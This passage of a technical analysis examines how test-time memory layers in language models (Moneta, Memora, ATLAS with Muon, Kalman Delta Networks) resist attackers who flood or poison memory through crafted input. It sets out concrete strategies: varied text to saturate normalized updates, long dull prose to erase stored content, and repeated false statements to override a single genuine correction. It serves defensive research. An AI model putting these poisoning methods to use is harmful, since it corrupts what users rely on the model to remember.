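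The other two MIRAS models do not cap the gradient. Moneta raises the error to a power p instead of squaring it. An error of 10 produces a gradient about three times as large as an error of 1 does when p = 1.5, and 100 times as large when p = 3, so some versions of this loss would help an attacker.

Memora keeps the squared error but requires the memory's entries to be positive and add up to one, like probabilities. According to *ATLAS*, the model takes the logarithm of each entry, subtracts the gradient step and applies a softmax. This keeps the memory from growing, but one write can still move most of the total into a single entry. If two entries are both 0.5 and a write adds 5 to the logarithm of the first, that entry rises to 0.993 and the other falls to 0.007. If clipping had reduced the 5 to 0.5, the first entry would have risen only to 0.62.

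Behrouz and colleagues report that the three models did better than Transformers, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on ordinary language modelling and reasoning. In their post, they describe Yaad as more robust to messy data but give no results on text with typos or other deliberate errors. *ATLAS* reports that Memora, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 15.90 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.60 for the Titans memory and 16.42 for Gated DeltaNet. At 760 million parameters, its perplexity was 22.28, worse than Titans (20.04) and Gated DeltaNet (21.18), although its reasoning accuracy almost equalled that of Titans. Bounding the memory in this way seems to reduce accuracy somewhat relative to Titans.

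A robust loss can't help a memory that uses a dot-product loss because, as Hu shows, the dot-product loss contains no prediction error to cap. Clipping could still limit the effect of an unusually long value vector.

In the layers with a squared-error loss, a cap would mostly limit the part of the gradient that comes from the memory's own prediction. When Hu removed that part in the experiment described earlier, the remaining gradient averaged 25% to 32% of the original length. Perplexity rose only slightly, but Hu had first rescaled the remaining gradient to the original length. The experiment therefore does not show how much a cap would hurt performance, especially when a user really does correct a fact.

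### Giving every direction the same strength

ATLAS limits writes in a different way, with an optimizer called Muon that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 for ordinary training. Any update matrix can be split into separate parts:

S = s₁u₁w₁ᵀ + s₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u have length one and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the vectors w. Each number s is the strength of its part. Muon replaces every nonzero strength with a number close to 1. The model then multiplies the result by the write step and adds the product to the memory.

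Suppose S combines two tokens with perpendicular keys and perpendicular errors of lengths 10 and 0.1. With θ = 0.5, ordinary gradient descent writes 5 for the first token and 0.05 for the second, while Muon writes 0.5 for both. Surprise no longer determines the size of a write, so the first token loses its advantage, but the second token's write is ten times as large as under gradient descent. The second token needed a correction of only 0.1, so its write overshoots by 0.4. Smaller write steps would reduce the overshoot.

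Repetition loses its advantage too, because ten identical statements add up to one strong direction, and Muon sets its strength to 1. Ten statements with unrelated keys and values produce ten directions, each at full strength. An attacker facing Muon would therefore write varied text, which also floods a memory more efficiently.

A larger gradient still gives an attacker some advantage in ATLAS because normalization comes after momentum. A crafted write decays inside the momentum S, but Muon keeps restoring it to full strength in the update until it is too weak for ATLAS's five approximate steps to do so. For a rough estimate, suppose these steps fully restore any direction with at least 1% of the strength of an ordinary token's gradient. With η = 0.9 and no later correction, a write that starts at the strength of an ordinary gradient stays at full strength for about 44 tokens, and one that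 starts ten times stronger does so for about 66. The stronger write therefore lasts only about 1.5 times as long, but both last much longer than the crafted text.

In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) also used Muon on a memory's weights, with chunks of at least 2,048 tokens and a dot-product loss. They wanted to prevent the weights from exploding or losing earlier content as gradients accumulated. They note that after normalization, the write steps set only the relative importance of tokens within a chunk. Cutting every write step in a chunk by 90% would therefore not change how much the chunk writes.

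A model with an ordinary memory can defend against a page of rubbish by using small write steps throughout. Cui's experiment with the 64-token store suggests that trained models do give less weight to surprising text that isn't useful. A model that applies its write steps before Muon loses this defence, because the normalization undoes any reduction applied equally to the whole chunk. The main equation of ATLAS avoids this problem by applying the write step after the normalization.

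Zhang and colleagues also rescale the memory's weights to a fixed length after each update, in place of a forget gate. This keeps the weights from growing, but each update shrinks the content already stored. If a row of weights has length one and a chunk adds a perpendicular row of the same length, rescaling leaves 71% of the old content. Five such chunks would leave 18%. Muon makes the update from a dull chunk as strong as the update from an informative one, so an attacker who can supply about 10,000 tokens might erase most of the earlier text from memory with unremarkable prose.

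There is evidence from ordinary training that normalization helps with faint but genuine facts. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model with Muon and with Adam, the usual optimizer. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. Using Muon only for the parts of the model that store associations gave a loss of 3.59, which is 94% of the improvement from using Muon throughout. In a separate task where some facts appeared far more often than others, the two optimizers learned common facts equally well, but Muon learned rare ones better.

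Wang and colleagues explain that the most frequent facts dominate an ordinary update, and that Muon makes the rates at which facts are learned more even. A memory that uses Muon might therefore preserve a fact that a user mentions once among much repetitive text. It would preserve a false statement that an attacker makes once just as well. Wang and colleagues' results concern training over thousands of steps, so they may not apply to a memory that reads each token only once.

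Adding or removing Muon has little effect on ordinary accuracy. In the ablation by Behrouz and colleagues, ATLAS without Muon had slightly better perplexity, 19.65 against 19.97, and slightly lower reasoning accuracy, 52.56% against 52.77%. OmegaNet, which uses neither Muon nor momentum, averaged 43.1% on six tasks that require recalling details from the context, against 43.7% for ATLAS. Behrouz and colleagues credit Muon with part of ATLAS's success on texts of 10 million tokens, but did not test its contribution there separately.

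### Write steps that depend on confidence

The Kalman Delta Networks of Bui and colleagues limit writes according to how well supported the stored content is. The full method keeps a matrix P of uncertainties for all directions a key can take. For a token with key k and noise r, it writes the error along

Pk/(r + kᵀPk)

If the uncertainty is p in every direction and the key has length one, this is the step β = p/(r + p) from the earlier example. In that example, nine consistent statements reduced the effect of a contradiction from 0.5 of the error to 0.09 of it.

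Neither p nor r depends on the error, so this method does not cap the write that a large error produces. With p = r = 1, an error of 10 produces a write of 5 at an unused key, compared with 0.91 at the well-supported key. The advantage over clipping is that the method can store a new fact at full strength, because uncertainty about its key is still high, and slows only revisions to established facts.

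The protection also weakens over time because the model adds some uncertainty at each token to allow for facts that change. If it adds 0.01 per token and nothing decays, p rises from 0.1 to 1.1 after 100 tokens, and a contradiction's write step returns to 0.52. Crafted text might speed this up, and it might also push r down to its floor of 0.01, where a contradiction would replace 91% of a fact that nine statements had supported.

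#### What the approximation loses

The practical versions replace the matrix P with one uncertainty value for each component of the key or, more simply, one for each head, so they can give too little protection to a key that the text has already confirmed.

If a key has 128 equal components, and p and r both start at 1, the exact method uses a write step of 0.09 for a contradiction that follows nine consistent statements. The version with one uncertainty per component uses 0.48, barely less than the 0.5 it would use at an unused key, because each component records only a 128th of the evidence from each statement.

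Bui and colleagues correct this by multiplying the recorded evidence by the number of components, which returns the write step in the example to 0.09. But the correction also shrinks the write step for other keys that use those components, even if the text has not confirmed them. After the same nine statements, a new fact whose key is at a right angle to the first, with components of the same size, would also have a write step of 0.09 instead of 0.5. An attacker whose text comes first could therefore repeat any statement to make the memory slow to accept whatever the user adds next. The uncertainty that builds up with each token would gradually undo this effect.

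The measurements suggest that trained models protect their contents less than these examples imply. In models with 750 million parameters, the average write removed 94% of the error at its own key without the correction and 83% with it. Multiplying the evidence by four times the number of components lowered the 83% only to 81%. These averages cover all tokens, including those with nothing stored at their keys, so the figure for well-supported facts could be lower.

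#### Results

The closest comparison is Kimi Delta Attention, which Bui and colleagues based their design on. The table gives results for models without attention layers. In the first retrieval task, the model has to find a UUID hidden in essays, and in the second it has to pick the right one of several hidden pairs. Both tasks use texts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | UUID found | Right pair found |
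|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | 750 million | 18.85 | 13.6% | 24.2% |
| One uncertainty per head | 750 million | 18.42 | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| One uncertainty per component | 750 million | 18.64 | 32.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1.3 billion | 15.40 | 43.2% | 26.6% |
| One uncertainty per head | 1.3 billion | 15.30 | 34.6% | 23.4% |
| One uncertainty per component | 1.3 billion | 15.04 | 48.6% | 33.8% |

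The more detailed version did better on both retrieval tasks at both sizes. Bui and colleagues think this is because it protects stored pairs from interference. A memory that resists accidental interference should also resist some flooding, but the surrounding text in these tests came from ordinary essays, so they didn't test deliberate flooding.

One of their ablations suggests a way to reduce the exposure with little loss in performance. They fixed both r and the uncertainty added at each token at 1, so the text could no longer influence either. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed, from 18.69 to 18.64, and average accuracy fell from 54.12% to 53.87%. They ran this test without the evidence correction and measured only short-text performance, so fixing these values might hurt performance more on long documents.

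### What a limit costs

The next table shows the size of one write under each method for a linear memory with unit-length keys. The write step is 0.5, except where the Kalman rule sets it, and c and δ are both 1.

| Method | Error of 0.1 | Error of 1 | Error of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Clipping or Huber loss | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Muon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kalman step, unused key | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
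| Kalman step, after nine consistent statements | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If ten tokens each have an error of 1 and use separate, unused keys, each token writes 0.5 under every method. Combining a Kalman step with a Huber loss would reduce the 0.91 in the last row to 0.09 and the 5 above it to 0.5, but it would leave these ten moderate writes unchanged.

A stricter limit slows a flood. In the earlier calculation, 256 random writes with β = 1 left 1.8% of a stored value in a memory with 64-component keys. If every error has length one and the model clips it to 0.2, each write has a fifth of its former effect, and 45% of the value survives. The attacker then needs about 1,280 tokens to reach 1.8%, which is still only two or three pages of text.

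Forgetting limits the accumulated size of clipped writes to θc/α, where α is the fraction of the memory lost at each token. With θ = 0.5, c = 0.2 and α = 0.01, the limit is 10, far more than an attacker needs to replace a value of length one. Raising α to 0.1 would lower the limit to 1, but the user's own facts would then have a half-life of less than seven tokens.

The same limit of 0.2 also makes the memory slower to learn correct information. A contract amendment that changes a stored value by 1 would move the reading by 0.5 without clipping and by 0.1 with it. The memory would then return something close to the old figure, and the user might not notice the error. The text would have to state the amendment five times to move the reading halfway to the new value, but contracts usually state an amendment only once. An attacker can repeat a false figure as many times as the page allows.
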